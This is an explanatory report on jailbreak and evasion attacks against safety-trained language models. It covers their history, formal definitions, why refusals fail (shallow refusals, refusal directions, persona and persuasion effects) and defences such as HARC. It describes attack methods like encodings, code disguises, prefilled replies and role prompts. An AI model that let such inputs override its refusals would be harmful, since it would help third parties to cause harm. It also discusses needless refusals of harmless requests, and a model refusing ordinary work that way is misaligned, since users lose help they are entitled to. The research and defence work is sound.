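# Evasion-style attacks on safety-trained language models: how they work, how to test for them and how to detect them

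## What evasion and jailbreaking are, and how they differ

A large language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. An evasion-style attack is an input crafted to make the model give a harmful or biased reply despite that training. The name comes from work on spam filters, where "evasion attack" has a narrower technical meaning and the attack succeeds when the filter gives the wrong label. The term overlaps with the better-known "jailbreak", and researchers sometimes use the two words for the same thing and sometimes for separate classes of attack. A jailbreak succeeds when the model's reply breaks a rule, so a tester who confuses it with evasion in the narrow sense can end up measuring the wrong thing.

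### How a language model writes a reply

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. From the tokens so far the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program draws one token at random, with those probabilities as the odds, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when the draw lands on a marker that ends the reply. If x stands for the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product of single steps:

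p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

So a model has no single answer to a prompt. It has a distribution of answers, and each reply is one draw from it.

A setting called temperature controls how much randomness enters the draw. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, then

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, then at temperature 1 the top token has a probability of about 67 percent and the bottom one 9 percent. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the bottom token's probability to about 2 percent, while raising it to 2 increases that probability to 19 percent. As the temperature nears zero, the program picks the top token every time. At ordinary settings, it can refuse a prompt one time and answer the same prompt another time.

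Application developers usually put a system prompt, a block of instructions about the model's role and limits, before the user's message. Instructions and data then reach the model through one channel, as a single run of text. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues trace many weaknesses to this arrangement in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. They compare the flaw to SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form can run as a database command.

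The model's habits come from training, which Vassilev and colleagues describe in four stages, using OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) as the example. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge amount of raw internet text, much of it poor. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on a small, carefully prepared set of ideal answers. People then compare replies, and a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Developers have since added other stages, notably reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but models still learn from bulk text first and have their behaviour shaped afterwards.

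Safety training is the part of that later shaping that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. A refusal is text that the program samples token by token, like any other reply. Safety training makes refusals very likely for harmful requests, but the model largely keeps the abilities it picked up in pre-training, and an attacker tries to get the model to use them.

Such training can make a model too cautious. In *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points), Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025) use the word "overkill" for a model that refuses a harmless question because of one dangerous-looking word. Their example is a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process. Any defence can therefore fail by refusing harmless requests as well as by allowing harmful ones.

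Many deployed systems add a guard classifier, a separate model that reads the prompt, the reply or the first model's internal signals and flags or blocks suspected misuse. Attackers can fool the guard too. Vassilev and colleagues also worry that it may fail on the same inputs that defeat the model it monitors, in which case it would add little protection.

### Where evasion comes from

Strictly, an evasion attack targets a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes such as spam and legitimate mail. Spammers used evasion attacks before researchers named them. *"In vivo" spam filtering*, a 2004 paper, describes an "arms race" that began with subject lines any filter could catch. Some filters began removing stray punctuation and false HTML tags from messages and counting them as further evidence of spam. Spammers also padded their mail with common English words because they knew filters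 weighed messages word by word.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues made this contest a research problem in 2004 with *Adversarial Classification*. They observed that nearly every method of learning from data assumes that the source of the data does not react to the learner. But spammers do react, because they want false negatives (spam that the filter lets through), so a filter can get worse quickly once it is in use.

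*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the subject, dates the field to work on spam in 2004, which showed that a few well-chosen changes could fool a simple filter and leave the message readable. Many later papers give the date as 2014, when attacks on image recognition became famous, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception. The NIST taxonomy goes back further, to a theoretical paper of 1988. *Wild Patterns* also describes how spammers began in 2005 to put their text inside pictures, where word-based filters could not read it. Defenders responded with fingerprints of known spam images and with software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then covered the pictures in random noise, much like the distorted letters that websites use to keep spam programs out.

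The idea fits in one line. Let f be the classifier, x an input that it labels correctly, y(x) the true label and d a measure of distance between inputs. An evasion attack looks for an x′ such that

d(x, x′) ≤ ε,  y(x′) = y(x),  f(x′) ≠ f(x).

In other words, x′ is close to x and has the same true label, but the classifier gets it wrong. Suppose a toy spam filter starts at −1, adds 2 for "free" and 1.5 for "winner", and labels any message with a total above zero as spam. A message with both words scores 2.5. If "meeting", "invoice" and "regards" have weights of −1, −1.2 and −0.8, a sender who adds all three brings the total down to −0.5, and the message goes through. The new message differs from the original by three words, and a human reader still sees an advertisement. Without the condition that the true label stays the same, a spammer who wrote a legitimate letter instead would count as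 a successful attacker.

In 2013 two groups independently replaced guesswork with calculus. One paper, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, carries the later date of its online posting. It treats a classifier as a score g(x) with a cut-off at zero, where positive means malicious, and states the attacker's task as follows:

minimise g(x′), subject to d(x′, x) ≤ dₘₐₓ.

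The attacker minimises the score rather than stopping at the threshold, because an input that barely crosses it fails as soon as the operator adjusts the threshold slightly. The method follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change moves the score fastest, and pulls the input back whenever it exceeds the permitted distance. An attacker who cannot see g can train a substitute on similar data and use that instead. The descent could reach regions where there are no real examples and the score means little, so Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulls the input towards known legitimate samples, although this required more changes to the input.

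How distance is measured depends on the application. For spam, it might be the number of words a sender can change before the message loses its point. Biggio and colleagues tried the method on malicious PDF files, where an attacker could add content but could not feasibly remove any. Even with this restriction, the detectors were easy to evade.

The other 2013 paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, found the same weakness in deep networks that recognise images, using altered pictures that looked no different from ordinary ones. Szegedy and his colleagues were puzzled that a network could do so well on ordinary test images and fail on near-copies of them. They guessed that the bad inputs are extremely rare but lie close to almost every normal input, somewhat as fractions lie close to every point on a line. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing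 Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed the weakness to the largely linear way in which networks add up their inputs, since many tiny changes that all push in one direction can produce a large total. The paper used the same idea to explain why inputs crafted against one network often fool another with a different design and different training data.

Some work on language models still uses "evasion" in the classifier sense. *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models* (Vitorino, Maia and Praça, 2024) tested five models that label film reviews as positive or negative by altering the reviews. Replacing words freely, about two or three per review, flipped 80 to 100 percent of the labels, and adding typing errors flipped 50 to 90 percent. Swaps from a fixed list flipped only 10 to 40 percent, but they needed about two queries to the model,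 compared with 85 to 381 for the other methods. Every rate is a multiple of ten, which suggests that each test used very few reviews, so the differences between models deserve little weight.

The models (BERT and its relatives) are small text classifiers that predate the chatbots, and the result gives no evidence about whether a current model would refuse a dangerous request. The study is more useful as a warning about the second condition in the formula. Vitorino and colleagues note that free replacement sometimes made a review less coherent. In one case, "opportunity" became "need" and "suspense" became "screenplay". A reader has to judge whether a review with such changes still has the same true label, because distance in words cannot determine that.

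### What a jailbreak is

NIST defines a jailbreak differently, without reference to an original input, a distance or a true label. Vassilev and colleagues use the word for any direct prompting attack intended to get around restrictions on what a model may produce, for example one that defeats a model's refusals so that somebody can misuse it. "Direct" means that the attacker is the system's main user and sends queries in the ordinary way. The system's owner imposes the restrictions through training or a system prompt.

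The two attacks also do different kinds of damage. Security specialists traditionally sort attacks by whether they damage a system's availability, its integrity or somebody's privacy. Evasion damages integrity, because it stops the classifier from doing its job properly. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues added a fourth category, "misuse enablement", and put jailbreaks there. A jailbroken chatbot may work perfectly well for the person typing, but it no longer keeps to the owner's limits on use.

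A jailbreak in the style of the earlier formula would read roughly like this. Let q be the forbidden request, s the system prompt, x′ the attacker's text, Y a reply that the program draws from the model, and J a judge that returns 1 when the reply fulfils the request in a harmful way. The attacker looks for an x′ that makes

P( J(q, Y) = 1 | s, x′ )

large, or merely large enough to pay off within the number of attempts at hand. The distance term has gone. A probability has replaced the fixed output f(x′), and a judge has replaced the comparison with a true label. Most of the practical trouble in testing comes from those changes.

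| | Evasion attack on a classifier | Jailbreak of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| System under attack | A spam filter, malware detector or image recogniser with a fixed set of labels | A model that writes free text, along with its system prompt and any guard classifier |
| What counts as success | The classifier gives the wrong label | The model gives a reply that its owner's restrictions forbid |
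| How far the input may change | Up to a set distance, with the true label unchanged | No agreed limit |
| Who bears the harm | People who rely on the label, such as the recipient of the mail | Usually third parties whom the reply helps to hurt; the user wanted the reply |
| How a tester checks success | By comparing the label with the true one | By having a person, word list, classifier or language model judge the reply |

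The row on harm has an exception. An attacker can craft a prompt that biases the replies given to an unsuspecting user, making that user the victim. NIST's definition excludes this case because the user is not the attacker.

### One word, several uses

The literature does not follow the distinctions in that table strictly. Vassilev and colleagues divide their taxonomy by type of system, with evasion under predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers, and jailbreaks under generative AI, which produces text and images. Yet their examples of evasion in text include an attack on chatbots that replaces a forbidden word with a picture made out of keyboard characters. The chatbot responded correctly when the word was written plainly but not when it was disguised. They class this as evasion because the meaning has not changed, and they put the "semantic distance" between the two prompts at zero.

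The example shows when a jailbreak is also an evasion attack. If we treat the model as a classifier with two outputs, refuse and comply, then the plain request is x and the disguised one is x′. Both are harmful, but the model classifies them differently. All three conditions of the formula hold, as long as distance means distance in meaning. Other jailbreaks fit the formula badly. When an attacker works on a model over a long conversation, there may be no single x to start from. Complying is also a poor proxy for producing harmful output, since a model can agree to a request and then give a useless answer.

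In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (June 2026) put jailbreaks and evasion under one heading and write that evasion "also targets safety classifiers and guard models". An attacker changes the script, formatting or language of a text so that the filter misses it but the meaning survives. The term "evasion" fits here because guard models are classifiers, and attackers get past them as they got past spam filters. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also don't treat the names of attacks as mutually exclusive, because real attacks combine several techniques, and this seems sensible.

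In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) sorted 56 attacks into seven classes of eight, with one class for evasion and two for jailbreaks (one with access to the model's internals, one without). Their eight evasion attacks mostly alter letters or words to mislead text classifiers, which is the old meaning of evasion. But their definition of evasion also includes inputs that get past content filters, and their example of a jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a chatbot's content filters, so the same attack could be classed as either. Lin and colleagues call the difference between an adversarial attack and a jailbreak "subtle" and distinguish them by whether the attacker wants a wrong output or a breach of safety guidelines. That distinction is workable, but it depends on whose guidelines apply. People outside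 the research literature also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak, as in the dispute over a finding against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

In the rest of this report, "evasion attack" keeps the meaning it has for classifiers, so it includes attacks on guard classifiers. A "jailbreak" is a prompt with which a user gets around restrictions on what a model may output. "Evasion-style attack" is the broad term for any crafted input that draws a harmful or biased reply from a safety-trained model without changing the model. It covers both jailbreaks that produce dangerous answers and prompts that an outsider crafts to slant what an unsuspecting user reads.

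Some related attacks fall outside these two categories. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data, so the model is damaged before anyone uses it. In what NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention, the attacker trains a finished model further until it stops refusing, which requires access to its weights or to a fine-tuning service. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, e-mail or document that the model later reads, and the user is often the victim.

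### Did language models make the problem harder?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the problems in research on attacks became harder to define, solve and evaluate when the field moved from classifiers to language models. According to the paper's subtitle, research on attacks against language models is not making any progress. The paper first appeared in February 2025 and is in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

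They discuss definitions first because the rest of their account depends on them. An attack on an image classifier succeeds when a small change to the image produces a wrong label, and anybody can check both. A jailbreak succeeds when the reply is harmful, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Early studies searched replies for set phrases. Later ones had another language model judge the replies, but its judgments rest on an equally vague idea of harm. Jailbreaks also have no limit on how much the attacker can change the input. Image researchers needed such a limit because replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack. A forbidden reply is forbidden whatever the prompt was, so there is no obvious limit to set on the prompt. Without one, however, it is unclear what counts as an attack. A user who pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it gets harmful text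 back but learns nothing of interest.

This makes the problem harder to solve. The gradient methods of 2013 worked on continuous inputs and had a clear score to minimise. Text is made of discrete tokens, and no formula measures harm, so researchers optimise stand-ins for it. In the evidence that Rando and colleagues had, most of it from 2024 or earlier, human experts found stronger attacks on language models than automated search did, whereas automated search was stronger for images. Defence is harder too. If an attacker can change an image only within a set limit, mathematicians can sometimes prove that no permitted change will alter the classifier's label. Jailbreaks have no such limit, so defenders can't get this kind of proof and rely on training on known attacks, detectors, and random alteration of the input.

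Jailbreaks are hard to evaluate, partly because many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even when the content is harmless. Attackers can also fool judges directly. A defence whose output filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly and still fail wherever the judge fails. Companies also change their models without notice, so other teams may be unable to repeat a test. Rando and colleagues list seven difficulties in a table and mark six as applying to jailbreaks, all except the one about the boundaries of training data.

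This comparison makes the older problems look better defined than they were. The well-defined one is the problem of images with tiny changes to the pixels, and Rando and colleagues themselves say that it was a simplification and that solving it was necessary for security but never sufficient. Spammers could change a message in any way that still sold the product, and when they moved their text into pictures, no measure of distance between words could have described the change. Malware authors had to keep the program working, which is also a condition on function. Vague limits on the attacker are therefore as old as the field. The open-ended output is new, and it means that somebody has to read the reply and decide whether the attack succeeded. The claims about defining success and about evaluation are therefore better supported than the claim about limits.

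One objection that Rando and colleagues address is that researchers chose the hard version of the problem, when they could have studied attackers who may only add a prefix of fixed length or edit a few words. They partly accept this, and recommend such well-defined sub-problems to anyone whose aim is scientific understanding. That advice is reasonable for research but less useful for testing a product, since a real attacker will not follow these restrictions.

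Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop, because an image classifier must label cats, and only cats, as "cat", whereas a language model only has to avoid producing certain things, whatever the context. The reply is that a person can split a harmful request into questions that are each harmless on their own and combine the answers afterwards, which makes it very hard to specify or check what the model must never produce. This reply seems right for general knowledge, but it is weaker where a computer can record whether an attack succeeded. In prompt injection, for example, the attacker's goal may be to make a model send an e-mail it should not send, and the paper acknowledges that a tester can measure success directly in such cases.

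The claim about human attackers is the most likely to become outdated. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues were already describing systems in which one model attacks a second and a third judges the results, with no person needed to refine the attempts. They also mention an attack by gradual conversation that people first carried out by hand and later automated with another language model. Programs can do one year what only experts could do the year before, so comparing people with the search methods of 2024 tells us little about the tools of late 2026.

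The subtitle's claim about progress is stronger than the paper's argument supports. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may well be harder to attack on average, but argue that the worst case has barely improved, since most models still produce harmful replies under attack. They also concede that layers of filters and monitoring have clearly protected users, but complain that the added complexity and secrecy keep outsiders from testing the result. If the average attack fails more often, that is progress for anybody whose attackers are mostly careless. For a model that could help with something catastrophic, progress against the best attacker is what matters. The paper gives better support for its point that nobody can measure that progress with much confidence, because the tests a defence survives today may be weak.

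## Why safety training fails, and which inputs exploit it

Developers keep adding to safety training, yet most models still give harmful replies to some inputs. Researchers have traced these failures to several weaknesses. Testers need to tell them apart because a different family of inputs exploits each one, and each needs a different repair. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, because outsiders cannot look inside commercial chatbots. Many of these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact attack success rates measured on them are out of date, but newer models may well have the same weaknesses.

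### Goals that conflict

Much later work builds on the explanation that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt gave in *Jailbroken* (2023). Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. These goals agree on most requests, and Wei and colleagues call the cases where they conflict "competing objectives".

Inputs that exploit this weakness make refusal conflict with the other two goals. Some constrain the form of the answer so that an ordinary refusal would break a harmless-looking instruction. Others give the model a role to play or claim a good purpose for the request. Safety training lowers the probability of complying and instruction training raises it, so the reply depends on which effect is larger for that input.

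Wei and colleagues tested whether the conflict was responsible by replacing the part of a prompt that favoured compliance with something neutral or with its opposite, while keeping the rest fixed. GPT-4 then stopped giving the forbidden answers. This is decent evidence, because a prompt that worked only by being long or strange should have kept working.

They also ran a larger test on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 requests adapted from the two companies' own red teaming and 317 generated by GPT-4. Attacks built on competing objectives, or on the gap in training coverage described below, succeeded on more than 96 percent of the requests, including all 32 adapted from the companies' red teaming. Any reply on the forbidden topic counted as a success, even if it was inaccurate. Both models are now several generations old, so the figure doesn't indicate how often these attacks would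 succeed on current ones.

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve the problem, because the conflict lies in what the training rewards. A developer can train a model to refuse more often, but it will then also refuse more harmless requests. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024. Average success across four kinds of attack fell from 43 percent to 7 percent, but the share of refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, rose from 11 percent to 49 percent.

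### Inputs that safety training did not cover

The other weakness Wei and colleagues identified is "mismatched generalization". Pre-training covers a much wider range of text than safety training does. A model can therefore learn to follow instructions in a rare language or an unusual encoding without being trained to refuse harmful requests in that form. Inputs that exploit this gap include requests written in disguised spelling, encodings, less common languages or computer code, and requests that demand an odd output format. In 2023, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 answered encoded versions of harmful requests that they refused in plain English.

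*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines this account by sorting failures by the domains of language that each stage of training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends it to combined techniques, which may succeed against a model that withstands each one separately.

Chua and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B further supervised training on harmful requests paired with refusals. The success rate of persuasive rewordings fell from 66 percent to 4 percent, but the success rate of requests disguised as programming tasks rose from 35 percent to 46 percent. Qwen-2.5-7B, another open model from 2024, showed a similar rise on disguised requests, from 42 percent to 51 percent. The extra training made both models safer on inputs that resembled the training examples, but no safer, and perhaps less safe, on other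 inputs. It also roughly doubled Llama's refusals of harmless XSTest prompts, to 24 percent.

One remedy is to widen the training data and have the model work out what a request is for before answering. *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) began with 4,994 short harmful requests on 48 topics. A second model rewrote them in slang and dialect, and surrounded them with role play, expert endorsements and other distracting context. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to summarize the user's intent and check it against eight categories of harm before refusing or answering. The attack success rate was close to zero across 26 types of attack, including some absent from the training data.

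A model that refuses everything would also have an attack rate of zero, so Yang and colleagues mixed in harmless questions, with the same reasoning steps followed by a normal answer. They found that the models kept their general abilities. The method should also help with conflicting goals, since the model states what the user wants before any instruction about the form of the answer takes effect. Its weakness, as with any training on examples, is that somebody has to think of the disguises, or something close to them, in advance.

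### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Even when safety training covers a request, it may affect only the start of the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases 96 percent of the time.

They then took the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had received no safety training, and started its replies with the opening words of a refusal. This reduced the share of harmful replies from 69 percent to between 2 and 16 percent, depending on the phrase. The base model already tended to continue a refusal as a refusal, because refusals in ordinary text continue that way. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect by making a few opening words more likely and changing almost nothing else.

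Qi and colleagues tested whether this had happened by comparing the safety-trained and base models token by token on the same harmful answers. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The models differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

The consequence follows from the product of probabilities that governs any reply. Let C be the event that the reply opens compliantly. Ignoring harmful replies that begin with a refusal,

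P(harmful reply) = P(C) · P(no refusal later | C).

If the first factor is 0.001 and the second is 0.95, the model gives a harmful reply about once in a thousand attempts and looks very safe. An input that raises the first factor to 0.9 raises the product to about 0.86, because the model still has only a 5 percent chance of refusing after a compliant opening. Training that reduced the second factor to 0.05 would lower the product to 0.045 against the same attack.

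Ordinary training rarely affects that second factor. People who write ideal answers do not start a harmful explanation and then break off to refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once these nearly always open with a refusal, there are almost no compliant openings to penalise.

Attackers can exploit this weakness with prompts that make a compliant opening more likely or, through some developer interfaces, by writing the start of the reply themselves. Random sampling also occasionally produces a compliant opening without either. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42 percent of cases when Qi and colleagues supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57 percent when they supplied 40.

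To train the model on the missing case, they wrote 256 examples in which a harmful answer begins and then breaks off into a refusal, and mixed them with harmless instructions. With 5 tokens supplied, the share of harmful answers fell from 42 percent to 3 percent, and with 40 tokens it fell from 57 percent to 5 percent. The training helped less against prompts from automated search, whose success rate on the same 330 requests fell from 37 percent to 18 percent. The model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8 percent to 49.5 percent, which is a small loss of usefulness, though a win rate reflects needless refusals only indirectly.

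Llama-2 is a 2023 model, and later researchers have extended the effect of training further into the reply. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of preference training suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies about three times as strongly, in total, as standard DPO. Average suppression between positions 20 and 100 of the reply rose from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. Replies that began compliantly were also less likely to continue harmfully. Shallow refusal therefore seems to result from particular training methods, and developers can reduce it.

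*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that harm can still be detected from a model's activations deep into a harmful reply. The signal is clearest when software reinserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn. The model therefore often has the information it needs to refuse late in a reply, but the usual training doesn't teach it to use that information when predicting the next token.

### A refusal signal that inputs can suppress

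Looking inside the model explains that missing connection more exactly. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called an activation, which later layers use to compute the next token. In Llama-3.1-8B, this list has 4,096 entries. A direction is a vector v with the same number of entries, and the dot product h · v measures how strongly an activation h points in that direction. Researchers have found directions that correspond to concepts such as sentiment or topic.

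*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) identified a direction for refusal in the activations of each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Erasing this direction made the models comply with harmful requests that they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

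A prompt can affect the same signal as activation editing, which is not itself an evasion-style attack because it changes the model. Arditi and colleagues found that text strings produced by automated search weakened the refusal direction as the model processed a harmful request. Because refusal depends on so narrow a signal, an attacker can concentrate on suppressing that signal.

Refusal is probably controlled by more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 sets of prompts that call for different kinds of refusal, such as unsafe requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions for these sets were related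 but clearly distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Removing the direction for unsafe requests left a refusal rate of roughly 30 to 50 percent on several of the other kinds.

Yet Joad and colleagues got nearly the same result whichever of these directions they strengthened. Refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts increased, and the choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. Anyone who tries to fix a model by strengthening a refusal signal should therefore expect more needless refusals, whichever signal they choose.

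#### Harm and refusal are separate

A better repair might start from the model's representation of harm, which is separate from its representation of refusal according to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because the software adds markers after the user's text. At the earlier position, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered it. At the later position, they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

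Grouping alone could have other explanations, so Zhao and colleagues added a test in which strengthening the two signals should produce opposite answers. They gave the model a harmless instruction and asked whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not, so it had to use an agreeable word to report harm. Strengthening the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the harm signal stays strong. In a longer post on the same work, they add that harm directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do.

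Chua and colleagues extended this to three families of attack and found a different pattern in each:

- Prompts that assign the model an unrestricted persona left the harm signal in place and suppressed the refusal signal.
- Rewordings by another language model suppressed the harm signal, while the refusal signal remained active.
- Requests disguised as computer code suppressed both, so that their activations looked much like those of harmless prompts.

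Once the model began writing its harmful reply, both signals returned strongly for the persona prompts and rewordings, but too late to change the course of the reply. For code, they returned only weakly.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) helps explain why the signals can separate. The study followed OLMo-3, an open model from 2025, through training. The directions that distinguish moral from neutral content formed during pre-training, and later training only rotated them. The refusal direction was largely new, with a cosine similarity of 0.155 to its nearest forerunner in the base model. Swapping parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests showed that about three quarters of what drives refusal lies outside the moral directions. Removing the refusal direction eliminated refusals but barely changed the model's moral judgments.

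This causal test covers only one model. A less extensive comparison suggested that refusal in Llama draws on broader moral content, so not every model may refuse on so narrow a basis.

#### Training the two signals to rise together

The separation suggests a remedy, which Chua and colleagues tested: train the model so that the harm and refusal signals rise together. Let p_harm and p_ref be the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the two directions, and let m be a target value. For a harmful prompt, the training penalty is

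max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

which falls to zero only when both signals reach the target. For a harmless prompt, the penalty is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which discourages both. The same terms apply to the first 32 tokens of the reply, so that a harm signal that appears late can still trigger a refusal. Further terms teach explicit refusals and hold the model close to its original behaviour on harmless requests.

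They compared the method, HARC, with several others. These include circuit breakers, which divert the activations that harmful requests produce, and RepBend, which bends activations along safety directions. In the table, "attacks" is the average success rate over four kinds of attack, and "needless" is the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

| Further training | Llama-3.1-8B: attacks | Llama-3.1-8B: needless | Qwen-2.5-7B: attacks | Qwen-2.5-7B: needless |
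|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 11% | 63% | 9% |
| Supervised refusals | 16% | 24% | 26% | 34% |
| DPO | 7% | 49% | 32% | 17% |
| Circuit breakers | 12% | 11% | 51% | 6% |
| RepBend | 8% | 88% | 2% | 100% |
| HARC | 9% | 4% | 13% | 3% |
| HARC and DPO | 2% | 10% | 26% | 6% |

RepBend has the lowest attack rate on Qwen, but only because the model refuses practically everything. HARC offers the best balance. It cut the attack rate sharply on both models and left each with the lowest rate of needless refusals in the table. Adding DPO brought the attack rate on Llama almost to zero, but raised the rate of needless refusals on CoCoNot, another test, from 8 percent to 20 percent. On Qwen, adding DPO doubled the attack rate, so a recipe that works on one model may not work on another.

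HARC helped least against code disguises, where the attack success rate on Llama fell only from 35 percent to 29 percent. It strengthens the model's existing harm signal, and these inputs produce hardly any. Chua and colleagues did not test attackers who know how the defence works, so it could fail much more often under determined attack. They did test attackers who can retrain the model, and about 160 harmful examples were enough to undo the protection.

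### Roles, conversation and persuasion

A deployed model usually has a system prompt that assigns it a role, and often has earlier conversation in its context. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether this context changes how well the same attack works. They use "operational state" to mean the condition that earlier text puts the model in.

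They created attacks against seven open models in their default state, using three methods, and then reused the same attack text under five other system prompts. Each prompt gave the model a personality high in one of psychology's "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. None of the prompts mentioned safety. GPT-4 judged the models' replies to 50 harmful requests. Temperature was zero, so random sampling could not account for differences. Without an attack, the models gave no harmful replies in any state.

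When an attack was used, the model's state sometimes changed the success rate greatly. One method succeeded on 2 percent of requests against Llama-2-7B in its default state and on 58 percent when the system prompt described a conscientious personality. Another method's success rate against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54 percent to 2 percent in the most resistant state. In 18 of the 21 pairings of model and attack, at least one personality made the model more vulnerable than it was by default. With five personalities compared against one default, this would often happen by chance, but chance does not explain an increase from 1 success in 50 requests to 29.

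No trait was consistently safe or dangerous. On Llama-2-7B, the conscientious personality raised the success rate by 56 percentage points under one attack, 4 under another and 0 under the third. Ordinary roles had large effects as well. Park and colleagues tested 15 role prompts from a popular public collection on Llama-2-13B, where the default success rate was 14 percent. The philosophy tutor prompt raised it by 50 points, and the performance engineer prompt lowered it by 10.

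They also rewrote each personality description ten times. The traits kept the same order of average success, so the meaning of the description affected the results. The wording also mattered, since the original agreeable prompt had a 6 percent success rate and its paraphrases averaged 18 percent. Models with similar average risk can also differ in how much that risk varies across states. Under one attack, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had default success rates of 88 and 90 percent, but across the personalities the first ranged from 72 to 84 percent and the second from 38 to 86 percent.

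All seven models date from 2023 or 2024, so shifts of this size may not occur in current commercial systems. Still, the study shows that a developer can unintentionally change a model's resistance by editing a system prompt that has nothing to do with safety. Park and colleagues suggest that safety training should aim for consistent refusals across many contexts instead of one default.

A measurement taken inside the model just before the reply began separated successful from failed attacks very well, and the average reading for each state closely tracked its success rate. This is a correlation, but Zhong and Li (2026) came closer to showing a cause in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. When they pushed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B towards a compliant persona, refusals of harmful requests fell from 97 percent to 2 percent. Removing the persona component at a late layer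 brought refusals back to 97 percent, while removing a random component had no effect. Adding the refusal signal at an early layer did not restore refusals, but adding it at a late layer partly did. It seems that the model still computed a refusal but the persona kept it from reaching the output.

More than half of the replies under the compliant persona were incoherent, so refusals fell by much more than usable harmful answers rose. Zhong and Li also changed activations directly, which is a stronger intervention than any role a user can describe in words.

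#### Social persuasion

Persuasion is another use of context. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply With Objectionable Requests*, researchers at Wharton's Generative AI Labs and the psychologist Robert Cialdini tested whether tactics that influence people also work on language models. They tried models from three leading developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, according to Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* (July 2026). Lennart Meincke, the principal investigator, concluded, "People can jailbreak or bypass protections with basic persuasion techniques".

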